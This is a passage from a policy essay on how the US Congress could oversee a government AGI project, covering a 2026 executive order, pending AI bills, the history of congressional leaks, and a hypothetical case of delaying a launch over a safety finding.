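A committee's majority decides whether to hold a hearing or issue a subpoena, so a minority member can do little more than ask. In August 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democrats wrote to the administration about its sudden restrictions on commercial models. They asked which officials judge a model's risk, by what standards and under what legal authority (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Even a senator with Warner's access had to ask these basic questions in a public letter. The letter set a 30-day deadline, which the senators had no power to enforce.

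Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Forethought had expected a Congress led by the president's opponents to have more incentive to oversee the government's use of AI. Such a Congress would also have more incentive to use an awkward safety finding for political attacks, which would give a project's leaders a reason to share less. Oversight that depends on rivalry between the parties would weaken whenever one party held both the presidency and Congress.

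Few members could interpret the evidence without help. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) writes that he has studied AI for four years and is still "far from an expert", and he doubts that all his colleagues have made the same effort. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had explained technical subjects to members. Forethought suggests re-creating the office, placing more technical experts in Congress and expanding GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security. Members would also have to read what they received. By most accounts, only a handful of senators read the full 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons before voting on the war.

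### The position in December 2026

Executive Order 14409 does not require officials to tell Congress the results of their tests on commercial models. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order for not providing Congress with even an unclassified summary and for giving GAO no role. The intelligence committees may still receive some information, because the NSA must keep them informed of its intelligence activities. However, officials could argue that testing a company's model is not an intelligence activity.

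The order also relies on existing appropriations, so it did not need a vote on new funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that this leaves the funding for some of the order's tasks unclear. A president could start the early stages of an AGI project the same way.

Outside groups want Congress to do more. In September, the advocacy group ARI and more than a dozen others told Senate leaders that lawmakers lacked "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models could do (ARI, 2026). Eleven AI bills had passed committees by then, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

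The three leading proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Their sponsors wrote all three with companies in mind.

#### FRONTIER

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

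Under the July version, Congress would have learned a fair amount about private models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress would receive every emergency order restricting a model and twice-yearly reports on the use of that power. GAO would report yearly on whether the private organisations that checked the companies were independent of the industry. Congress would also get a yearly account of safety incidents, but only in anonymous, combined form and without anything that could compromise national security.

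Little of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have applied to a government laboratory. The Act defined a developer as an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce. It required continuing outside assessment only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, and a government laboratory with no sales would have had no revenue. A large contractor might have qualified, but the definition of catastrophic risk excluded "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the contractor could have argued that its work for the project was exempt. The exclusion has an innocent purpose, since Congress would not want to regulate military operations through the Commerce Department, but in a national project it would have put the most important risks outside the Act's scope.

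#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Such a requirement would not cover internal deployment.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to what an AGI project would need. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

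The bill's sponsors present it as a check on an industry that should not police itself (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It might still cover companies in a consortium. But even if Congress extended it to government projects, government evaluators would no longer be outsiders in a nationalised laboratory.

SAFE AI is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. Rules on a government project are more likely to pass as part of a yearly defence or intelligence bill. Forethought recommends this route because Congress has to pass those bills. The defence act passed in December 2025 already had provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech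 Policy Roundup*.

### The risk of leaks

Legislators and their staff do leak. In November 1949, while the debate over the hydrogen bomb was still secret, Senator Edwin Johnson of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said on television that American scientists wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In 2002 the NSA's director spoke to the intelligence committees about messages the agency had intercepted on the eve of the September 2001 attacks, and CNN reported their wording soon afterward. Investigators suspected a senator, but prosecutors brought no charges.

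The worst known losses of American secrets came from inside the agencies and laboratories. Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI. Comparing the executive branch with the legislature on this basis is a little unfair, because the executive has far more people with access and holds the most damaging details. Even so, the record gives little reason to think that a few dozen legislators and staff would be a project's weakest point.

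The loss of a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb in 1953 shows how hard it can be to assign blame, since both Congress and the bomb programme played a part. The joint committee's staff had written the paper as part of a history meant to show that the programme had moved too slowly. John Wheeler, a physicist working on the bomb, lost the paper on an overnight train to Washington, and nobody ever found it.

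Legislators who leak seem most likely to reveal that a classified program exists or that officials are arguing about it. Such a leak about an AGI project could do real harm, because a rival who learned that a breakthrough was near might cut its own safety tests. But a committee does not need to see the weights or the training methods to judge whether the project is ignoring a warning. The project could send every committee member the safety findings and dissents, and show technical details only to a few expert staff in a secure room.

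### The test case

If the project in the test case were a waived special access programme, a few senior members of Congress would receive information about its cost and progress once a year. They might learn months after the launch that the project had met its schedule.

Suppose that Congress has created a committee like the one on atomic energy, with its own AI specialists and a right to see every safety finding and dissent on the day it is written. On the second day, one of the specialists reads about the suspicious runs and explains them to the chair. By the end of the week, the chair is asking the director in a closed hearing when the project will repeat the runs.

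The committee could not order the director to wait, but it could write to the president or threaten next year's budget. A director who expected to need that money might agree to a short delay. If the chair belonged to the president's party and wanted the launch, the members with doubts could not have called the hearing.

A rule already written into the project's funding would help more. If the project could not spend money on deployment until 30 days after the committee received the finding and its evidence, the launch would slip by at least two weeks, which might be long enough to repeat the runs. Congress would probably let the president skip the wait in an emergency by signing a statement of reasons, and the president could cite the intelligence about the rival as a reason.

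The members would have read that intelligence too, and a senator who delayed the model might have to explain to voters why a rival had caught up. Some of the loudest demands to launch on time could therefore come from the committee, just as a congressional committee pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.
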